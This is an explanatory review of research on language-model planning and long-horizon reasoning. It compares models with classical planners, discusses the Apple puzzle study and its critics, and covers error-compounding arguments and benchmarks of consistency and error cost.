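| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025 edition) | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 edition) | 155 | 146 |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved none of the standard tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of them, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 65%. Gemini's lead was 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, and could easily disappear on a new set, so the two are best treated as equal. Corrêa and Seipp also helped build Scorpion Maidu. Any resulting bias would presumably have favoured the planner, which makes their result for Gemini more credible.

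GPT-5 and LAMA are also level in total, but their scores in the individual domains differ widely:

| Domain | What the agent must do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
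| Miconic | Carry lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet and send data | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 21 |

GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Spanner and Childsnack combined, and 49 fewer in the other six domains. With a different choice of eight domains, one of them would probably have clearly outperformed the other. The Spanner results depend on how LAMA estimates its distance from the goal. In Spanner, the agent walks towards a gate and cannot go back, and each spanner tightens only one nut. LAMA's estimate partly ignores the facts that actions make false, so it assumes one spanner can tighten every nut. GPT-5 apparently picked up every spanner on the way,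 as a person would.

Newer models still trail the planners in some domains. In the 2026 results, they solved 16 Rovers tasks to the planners' 34, and 36 Miconic tasks to the planners' 45. A simple strategy works in Miconic, since the lift can fetch the passengers one by one and take each to the right floor. But with up to 470 passengers, the plan may run to more than a thousand actions, and one wrong action makes it invalid. The models' failures there are therefore more likely to come from mistakes in individual actions than from a bad strategy. Still, several of the models' valid plans in the 2025 edition had more than 500 steps.

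The obfuscated tasks directly tested the retrieval theory, since they were both new and stripped of familiar words. Models that could only adapt plans from similar text should have failed nearly all of them. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its score and DeepSeek R1 about two-fifths, so both relied considerably on the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the obfuscated version in half of the domains, including Blocksworld, where its score rose from 21 to 28. Some of this improvement may be chance, but the model also used many more tokens on the obfuscated tasks it solved, and Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the extra computation made up for the missing meaning.

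A weaker version of the retrieval theory is still possible. Corrêa and colleagues found signs that Gemini recognised some of the domains despite the random names. Blocksworld's four actions have a distinctive pattern of preconditions and effects, and a model that recognises it could recall a general strategy, such as putting everything on the table first. The model would still have to apply that strategy to a new task without making an illegal move, which is more than retrieving a plan. But its score might overstate how well it would plan in a domain that nobody had written about.

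The planners needed far less computing power than the language models. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per task. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the language models whose hardware requirements outsiders can estimate with some confidence, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, a modest sum for a few hundred plans, but a planner can usually produce a plan almost for free if the task is already written in PDDL. With more time and memory, the planners might also solve more tasks.

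### Why other tests give worse results

Several other recent tests of planning led to much more pessimistic conclusions. In most cases, older models or the test conditions explain at least part of the difference.

ACPBench Hard, by Kokel and colleagues, breaks planning into eight smaller skills and tests them with 1,040 questions from 13 domains. Some questions require a model to list every action that is possible in a given state or describe what an action would change. Others require it to identify an action that can never become possible, the first illegal step in a sequence, or a fact that every plan must make true along the way. The model o1-preview scored 89% on describing an action's effects and 80% on choosing a next action on a shortest route to the goal. But no model listed the possible actions correctly more than 44% of the time, and none exceeded 13% on identifying actions that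 can never become possible. The researchers concluded that even the best models have a very long way to go before they can plan reliably.

Kokel and colleagues presented this work at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, but the 15 models date from 2024 and 2025 and include neither GPT-5 nor any Gemini model. The researchers also capped answers at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for OpenAI's GPT OSS models, and reasoning models routinely write more than that before they answer. DeepSeek R1 scored lower on six of the eight skills than DeepSeek V3, a related model that does not reason at length, which suggests that the cap cut off many of R1's answers. The researchers reported that the higher limit did not improve results for GPT OSS, but 4,000 tokens is still low for a reasoning model. GPT OSS 120B picked a good next action in 78% of cases but scored 0% on listing the possible ones. A fault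 in reading its answers seems likelier than such a gap in ability, especially as the scoring software took only the first answer it found in the output.

The scoring was also strict. A list of possible actions counted only if it was complete and contained nothing else. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57% instead of 44%. A planning program needs the complete list because it could miss the only solution if an action is left out. A model that writes its own plan needs only one suitable action at each step, so it can plan well and still fail this question. The scores on actions that can never become possible are harder to excuse. o1-preview answered few of these questions correctly, and more than half of its correct answers were "None", in cases where every action could eventually become possible. It rarely identified an impossible action.

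*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested four newer models with much larger budgets, allowing up to 64,000 tokens and half an hour per answer. Each model attempted 50 sliding-tile puzzles with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. The hardest puzzles of this kind need 31 moves. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles on the first try when the prompt described a search method, and about 8% with plain instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the 50. When GPT-5-Thinking got up to three more attempts, with its errors pointed out and the length of the shortest solution as a hint, its success rate rose to 68%. The puzzles it solved this way took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens.

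A shortage of tokens doesn't explain these failures. Gemini's most common error was an illegal move, which any checker would reject, so it evidently failed to track the board. Unlike VAL, the test also failed an attempt as soon as it returned to an earlier position, even if later moves would have reached the goal. But the main reason models did so much better on the competition tasks may be the tasks themselves. Childsnack and Spanner have simple strategies that involve little searching. Sokoban and Floortile are more like the tile puzzle, because a careless move can block later ones, and GPT-5 solved only 15 and 10 tasks out of 45 in those two domains, respectively.

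Schepanowski and Ling also had the models solve the puzzle one move at a time. Each prompt gave the current board, a list of legal moves and the model's previous move. No model solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. They concluded that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. But the prompts left out the earlier boards and the reasoning behind earlier moves, and a run ended when the model repeated a position, even though it had no record of the positions it had visited. A perfect planner could still solve the puzzle without memory by finding a shortest route from each new board and taking the first step. The models could not do that, but the test does not show how they would perform with a record of their own moves, which most harnesses keep.

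*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) is the most recent of these studies, though it used some of the oldest models. The researchers tried to separate the difficulty of a problem's structure, measured by the length of its shortest plan, from the difficulty of its wording. They gave 40 Blocksworld tasks to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and replaced more and more of the names with meaningless ones. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with all the original names to 40% with none of them. The tasks were otherwise the same, so only the wording can account for a real change. With 40 tasks the margins of error are wide (52–80% and 26–55%), but the drop is probably real.

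Answers in this study were limited to 2,048 tokens, which would have severely hampered a reasoning model. The limit may have mattered less for Qwen 2.5, which does not write out long reasoning, because the tasks could be solved in about ten actions or fewer. The age and type of the model probably explain more of the result. The paper's abstract begins with the claim that large language models "perform poorly on classical planning", without specifying which ones. In the body of the paper, the researchers state that they could not afford to test the strongest commercial models and make no claim about them. A reader who saw only the abstract could easily miss that Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched the best planner five months earlier.

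In the same study, Qwen 2.5 was shown 20 tasks with the lengths of their shortest plans, then rated the difficulty of tasks from other domains. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the true lengths, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Qwen 2.5 could therefore judge fairly well how long a plan had to be, even in a delivery domain where it produced no valid plans in 40 attempts.

### Shortest plans, guarantees and unfamiliar problems

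In many practical uses, a plan also has to be short. A delivery route that reaches every customer but doubles the mileage is valid but not useful. Corrêa and colleagues' comparison with the planners doesn't address this, because they counted any valid plan. Researchers have assessed validity and length separately since the first reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether o1's plans worked, whether they were as short as possible, and whether the skill carried over to other problems. They found that o1-preview was good at obeying constraints but had trouble with decisions and memory, especially in spatial tasks. In the sliding-tile study, GPT-5-Thinking took an average of 49 moves on the puzzles it solved with help, although 21 would have been enough. The prompt allowed any solution, so this isn't a fair test of whether the model can find the shortest one. None of these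 studies shows that a current model can dependably find the shortest plan on large tasks.

Language models also lack two guarantees of classical planners, soundness and completeness. A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists, given enough time and memory. Schepanowski and Ling observed that models often present a faulty sequence of moves as though it solved the puzzle. Adding an external checker such as VAL makes the combined system sound, so as models have improved, Kambhampati's practical advice has held up better than his claim that they cannot plan. But a checker does not make the system complete. If a model fails to find a plan in a hundred attempts, one may still exist, a possibility that a classical planner can rule out by searching every reachable state.

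It is also unclear how well models plan in entirely new domains. The eight competition domains have been public since at least 2023, and some for decades, so a model may already know strategies for them even when the tasks are new and the names are random. A researcher could test this by inventing a domain with unfamiliar rules, checking that no known strategy fits it, and comparing a model with a planner there. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well in that domain as on the obfuscated tasks, that would be strong evidence against the retrieval theory.

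Most planning outside the laboratory, such as organising a conference or moving a hospital ward, has no PDDL description. Someone has to decide which facts matter and which actions are possible, and a language model can help with that, while a classical planner cannot. But VAL checks a plan only against the description it receives. If the model writes the description and omits the fact that trucks need fuel, VAL will accept a plan in which a truck runs out of fuel partway.

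## Does failure on long problems show that a model cannot reason?

A plan of 500 actions fails if a single action is illegal, so a solver that is nearly always right can still fail most long tasks. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
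|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Solving the formula for the number of steps, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) do in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gives the last column. A solver completes tasks of about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s.

A solver that makes an error on one step in a hundred, but catches nine in ten of its errors in time, has an effective error rate of one in a thousand. Catching those errors raises its success rate on a 100-step problem from 37% to 90%, but raises its score on a benchmark of single steps only from 99% to 99.9%. An assessor who looks at the single-step scores may conclude that progress has stalled just as models become able to do tasks ten times as long.

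### LeCun's argument and its assumption

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at a New York University debate in March 2023 that language models must fail on long outputs. His slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that they write token by token). He reasoned that if every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Dziri, Lu and colleagues made a similar argument in *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of tasks that require many dependent steps. In one task, a model has to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours.

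The weak point in LeCun's argument is its assumption that errors are independent. His slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The argument also assumes that errors are permanent, so its formula counts a reasoning model as having failed even if it corrects a wrong intermediate result before answering. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes real systems, particularly those in which a checker guides the model.

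Errors may also fall mostly on a few tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes key tokens, on which the rest of a text depends, from the many that are almost determined by what precedes them. If k of n tokens are key, the formula becomes

P(success) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the rest have an error rate of 1 in 100,000. The model then gets the whole text right about 81% of the time. If every token had an error rate of 1%, it would practically never succeed. The higher success rate depends on key tokens becoming rarer as texts grow, which is plausible for an essay but less so for a list of puzzle moves, where every move matters.

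### The Apple puzzle study

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which seemed to give direct evidence of a limit on models' reasoning. The researchers gave models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the results, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

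| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
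| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

The researchers compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without reasoning at length first. They paired Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

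On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. This drop was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

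The researchers then put a solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving skills that carry over to larger problems.

Compounding errors account for part of the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a solver that gets 99.5% of its moves right would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and under 1% with ten. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would fall sharply as disks were added, even though it was equally reliable at every move.

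*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Models wrote the first moves of a puzzle with ten disks, whose labels the researchers had shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The neighbouring-numbers task from *Faith and Fate* gave the same kind of curve, even when the prompt included the algorithm.

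A small, constant error rate cannot explain all of Apple's results, however. If every move carried the same risk of error, a model's first mistake would come at about the same move in any large puzzle. Claude typically made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, it went wrong by about the fourth of eleven moves, which probably means it had trouble with that puzzle's rules. One of its reasoning traces supports this explanation. With only two pairs to ferry, Claude wrongly identified a rule violation.

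### Objections and replies

Within days, Alex Lawsen posted a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited most of it to Anthropic's model Claude Opus. He argued that the tests had measured how much a model can write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Some models had also written that they would stop early to keep the answer short.

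Lawsen also showed that some of the river crossings had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet Apple's software had scored every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. When he asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he acknowledged running too few trials for reliable statistics.

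The rebuttal also had errors. An earlier version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step of their reasoning. If so, they would run out of tokens at about seven disks, which happened to match the point where their performance collapsed. Commenters pointed out that models don't write this way. The earlier version also gave five tokens per move in its text but used ten in its formulas. In the corrected version, Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggested that the models had chosen to stop.

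Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper by dropping the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Running out of room or abbreviating the answer would not explain an illegal move at that point.

Their other replies are less convincing. To rule out bad luck in the random choice of tokens, they ran DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its highest-scoring token. It still collapsed, and slightly earlier. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so accumulated mistakes could still have caused the collapse.

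They also reported that supplying an algorithm did not help with Checker Jumping, although it is less well known than the Tower of Hanoi and models are less likely to have memorised its solution. However, the algorithm they supplied consists only of trying possible moves and backing up when stuck. The model still had to search for a solution, so this did not test whether it could follow instructions.

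The two sides were asking different questions about the use of programs. Shojaee and colleagues compared a model that uses tools to a student who has software do the integrals in a mathematics exam. That is a fair reason to forbid tools when testing what a model can work out unaided, but someone who needs the puzzle solved doesn't care whether the model writes the moves or a program that prints them. The program also shows that the models had learned a method for the Tower of Hanoi, though not that they could devise one for an unfamiliar puzzle, since the solution appears in many textbooks.

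The main observations hold despite these objections. The models of early 2025, working without tools, failed on puzzles well within their token limits, and they wrote less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed. Nobody has settled why they wrote less. The Tower of Hanoi results show that a model can know a method and still fail to carry it out for 200 moves, but this doesn't show that it cannot reason. River Crossing with three pairs is the best evidence of a failure of reasoning, because a solution takes only 11 moves, too few for small slips to explain the failure. None of the results establishes a lasting limit. In the planning tests described earlier, models released within a few months of Apple's study wrote valid plans of more than 500 steps.

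### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires no planning. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total, so additional turns require no new knowledge.

Without written reasoning, most models almost always got the first step right but soon made errors. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models went much longer without one, although the task required no extra knowledge.

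The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the less accurate the model was. Very large models stayed nearly perfect when the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse when some were wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. For such models, the estimate pⁿ is too high, because one error makes the next more likely.

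Reasoning models did not show this self-conditioning. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning traces showed that they did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the record also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models.

The researchers then tested how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right:

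| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek V3, answering directly | No more than 6 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would be making about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. That does not mean it could make 2,000 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, because each move depends on the last, whereas a sum can be split into parts and added in any order. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their addition task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

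Models need to write out their working to complete these long runs. *Think Fast* (2026) found that even the strongest models it tested can reliably follow data through only five or six links when they have to answer immediately. An assessor who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore conclude that a model cannot do a ten-step task when, with reasoning on, it could do one with several hundred steps.

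### A million moves without an error

If a model can apply the method but makes occasional mistakes, software that catches them should make it reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning. With an error rate of about one in a thousand moves, the model would have almost no chance of finishing without a mistake.

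Their system asks the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns a move and the new position. The software collects several independent answers and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. It discards any answer that is too long or wrongly formatted, because the model had often become confused in such answers. If each vote is right with probability p and the wrong votes all agree with one another, which is the worst case, the accepted answer is right with probability

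P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, about one accepted move in a billion is wrong, so the system should complete the puzzle about 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.99 and the same lead, the chance is 34%, but a lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

The model usually got single moves right, but the researchers provided the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Their software passed the position from one call to the next, so the model never had to keep track of a long history. The software also ran the model more than three million times to get enough votes. The result is therefore evidence about a system built around a model, and only weak evidence about what GPT-4.1 mini can do when given the puzzle directly. It does show that a long process relying on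 a language model can succeed despite errors in individual steps.

Voting worked partly because the model rarely made the same mistake twice. In two runs on a sample of 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. The method also requires steps small enough for two correct answers to match exactly. Two good versions of a paragraph in a legal brief would almost never match, and nobody can list in advance the steps needed to write the brief.

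In the Checker Jumping puzzle, models do make the same mistake repeatedly. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 and two open models the best strategy for the puzzle and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. For those moves, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, and 96% with 16. So a model that fails at one size won't necessarily fail at all larger sizes.

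Different models had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty lies at least partly in the model. Pushkin and Abbé got past most of the hard moves by having the model write eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, then comparing predictions made from successive positions. This way, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. Accuracy in Apple's study had collapsed at 24 moves, but those models had to produce the whole solution in one answer, so the newer model explains only part of the difference.

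### Results from 2026

Newer models still do worse as problems get longer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than half beyond a certain size, and writing more did not reliably help the models.

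They interpret the sudden drops as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, since a model that truly followed an algorithm should get worse gradually. But they also give the formula for how errors compound over the steps of the Tower of Hanoi, and note that it produces a sharp collapse. A solver that follows the right algorithm but occasionally slips would therefore fail their test. They also place the "collapse threshold" wherever accuracy falls most steeply, and every falling curve has such a point. Their results confirm that large puzzles remain hard for these models but don't establish the reason.

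Length also matters in less artificial tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional worlds in which events unfold in several stages. GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 stages were about a fifth of its scores on short sequences, but they fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex harness. The scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell sharply at around five stages without a harness and more gradually with one. Longer sequences may also contain harder stages, so compounding errors may not explain the whole decline, but the harness made a large difference to both models on the same tasks.

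In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), models work on long computing tasks by typing commands and receive credit for partial progress. In July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best model was Grok 4.5, which earned at least 95% of the credit on 13 of 46 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on seven. Grok 4.5 earned about half of the credit on average, so it often got well into tasks that it did not finish. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), with 77 tasks and 15 models, found that models struggle to keep working productively and preserve what they have achieved, as well as to reason through individual steps. Partial credit is the more relevant score for a user who can take over a half-finished job, but someone who wants to leave a model unattended needs to know how often it finishes.

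## Why do models that solve hard problems make severe errors on easy ones?

Long tasks give a model many chances to make a mistake, but language models also fail at questions that take a single step. By November 2026 they had helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet models from several developers still miscounted coffee mugs in a picture. Researchers use the term "jagged capability" for strengths and weaknesses that do not match what people find easy or hard.

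The errors seem to have several causes. Models do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, when an obvious cue is misleading, and when a question depends on fine visual detail. Developers have also concentrated training on work that software can check. But a model that gets an easy question wrong may get it right on the next try, so an assessor needs to know how consistent the errors are before looking for a cause.

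### Success once and success every time

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries, and its chance of succeeding in all k, are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. Two models with the same score on one try can differ greatly on the other measures. For example, model A might always solve nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth, while model B has a 90% chance of solving each task.

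| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B: fails at random | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

People who use model A can learn which tasks to avoid giving it. Users of model B can never be sure of any single answer, but they can try again if they have an easy way to recognise a correct one. Users can't tell from a score of 90% on one try which kind of model they have.

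Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this distinction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, some in text and some with pictures. One picture shows a neon sign, and the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants. To pass a family on the strictest score, a model must answer all four variants correctly in repeated runs.

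The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on one try. On the strictest score they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, so even the best model failed about one family in thirteen. If each variant is run four times, passing a family requires 16 correct answers. A model that made random errors on 3% of questions would pass only 61% of families. The five models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families, as model A's are.

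They also solved every family within four tries, which suggests that they rarely lacked the ability altogether. The gap between success within four tries and the strictest measure was much larger for weaker models. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare in detail solved at least 98.5% of families within four tries, but the least consistent scored 18.6% on the strictest measure. However, a model can also succeed within four tries by guessing. One that chose at random among four possible numbers of mugs would be right at least once 68% of the time.

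The researchers selected the questions for difficulty, so none of these figures estimates how often models blunder in everyday use. In May and June 2026 they asked five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each candidate question four times and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. One of the five was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, so a question could qualify even if the strongest models always answered it correctly. The filter still removed every question that all five models got right all four times, which probably includes most of what people ask. The researchers also required that a failure would look absurd for such a capable model. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* states that leading models made significant progress on the questions over the following six months.

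Everyday work is harder than these questions, even when it needs no special expertise. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 100 errands based on more than ten million real requests to AI assistants, such as finding a restaurant for a group or checking a bill. The models worked in folders with a median of 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Each model ran in up to five harnesses, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in November 2026. Three models averaged above 60%: GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. The lowest average was 18.8%.

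Average pass rates differed little between harnesses, ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%, but some models varied much more. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in one harness and 38.1% in another.

The top three models' scores are too close to rank them, especially as GPT-6.1 Sol also graded 90 of the tasks. It had helped to write the scenarios behind the tasks, and the researchers had used it and Claude Opus 5.5 to check whether the finished tasks were hard enough. Either role could have shifted its score. The finding that no model came close to passing every task is much more reliable.

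Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, reports how consistent GPT-6 Astra was over three tries. Its results lie about midway between those of a model that always fails the same tasks and one that fails at random:

| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | At least once in three tries | All three tries |
|---|---|---|
| If it always failed the same tasks | 62.5% | 62.5% |
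| Actual result | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| If it failed at random | 94.7% | 24.4% |

The model passed about half of the tasks on all three attempts, failed a quarter on all three, and was inconsistent on the rest. About two-thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it never passed, so trying again would often not have helped. Some of the inconsistency may come from the grader, which judged each run only once.

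Other tests of computer work show similar gaps. On MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications, the best combination of model and harness solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries but only 58.6% all four times, according to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026). Developers have begun to publish results for repeated attempts too. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it reported that the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

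### How bad are the errors?

In one ShellBench task, the assistant has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that settled the budget and the timing. Models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Of the 379 failures, 331 were solely for not naming the files. Most of the failed answers would probably have satisfied someone planning a dinner, but they received the same grade as a recommendation of a closed restaurant would have.

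Other failures on the same benchmark could have caused harm. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In one task, agents overlooked that someone had to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts.

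A pass rate counts all these errors equally, but a user's expected loss is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by its cost, summed over all kinds. Suppose one assistant makes an error costing $10 on one task in ten, and another makes an error costing $10,000 on one task in a hundred. The second assistant is right more often, 99% of the time compared with 90%, but it loses an average of $100 per task compared with $1.

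Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) directly measured the size of a model's errors in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex on a statistics competition that academic teams had entered ten years earlier. Each team wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Treatment was not random, so comparing treated with untreated people would mislead, as when doctors mostly give a drug to healthier patients. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The teams never saw the data and worked from written instructions. Perrett and colleagues gave the model the same instructions as its prompt.

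The main measure was the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √[ (1/7700) × Σ ((estimateᵢ − true effectᵢ) / σᵢ)² ]

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the outcome in dataset i. Dividing by it puts all the datasets on one scale, on which statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 large. The researchers had the model write the program 20 separate times:

| Method | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
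| Causal forests, from a ready-made software package | 8 | Errors close to those of middle-ranking experts |
| Weighting methods, written from scratch | 9 | Poor; five had errors between 3 and 219 billion standard deviations |
| Program did not run | 3 | No estimates |

The two worst programs had errors above 100 billion standard deviations. Perrett and colleagues traced the extreme results to subtle conceptual mistakes, including incorrect weights. Weighting methods count some people more heavily than others, typically by dividing by the estimated probability that a person would receive the treatment they got. If a program lets that probability fall almost to zero, the weight becomes enormous. Since the measure squares each error before averaging, a few of the 7,700 datasets could account for errors this large.

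Anyone who looked at an estimate that was wrong by billions of standard deviations would probably discard it. An error of 3 standard deviations is more likely to go unnoticed, and in a medical study it could reverse the conclusion. One of the two worst programs still did well on another of the competition's measures, the share of its 95% intervals that contained the true effect. That share was close to 95%, but only because the intervals were tens of billions of standard deviations wide on average.

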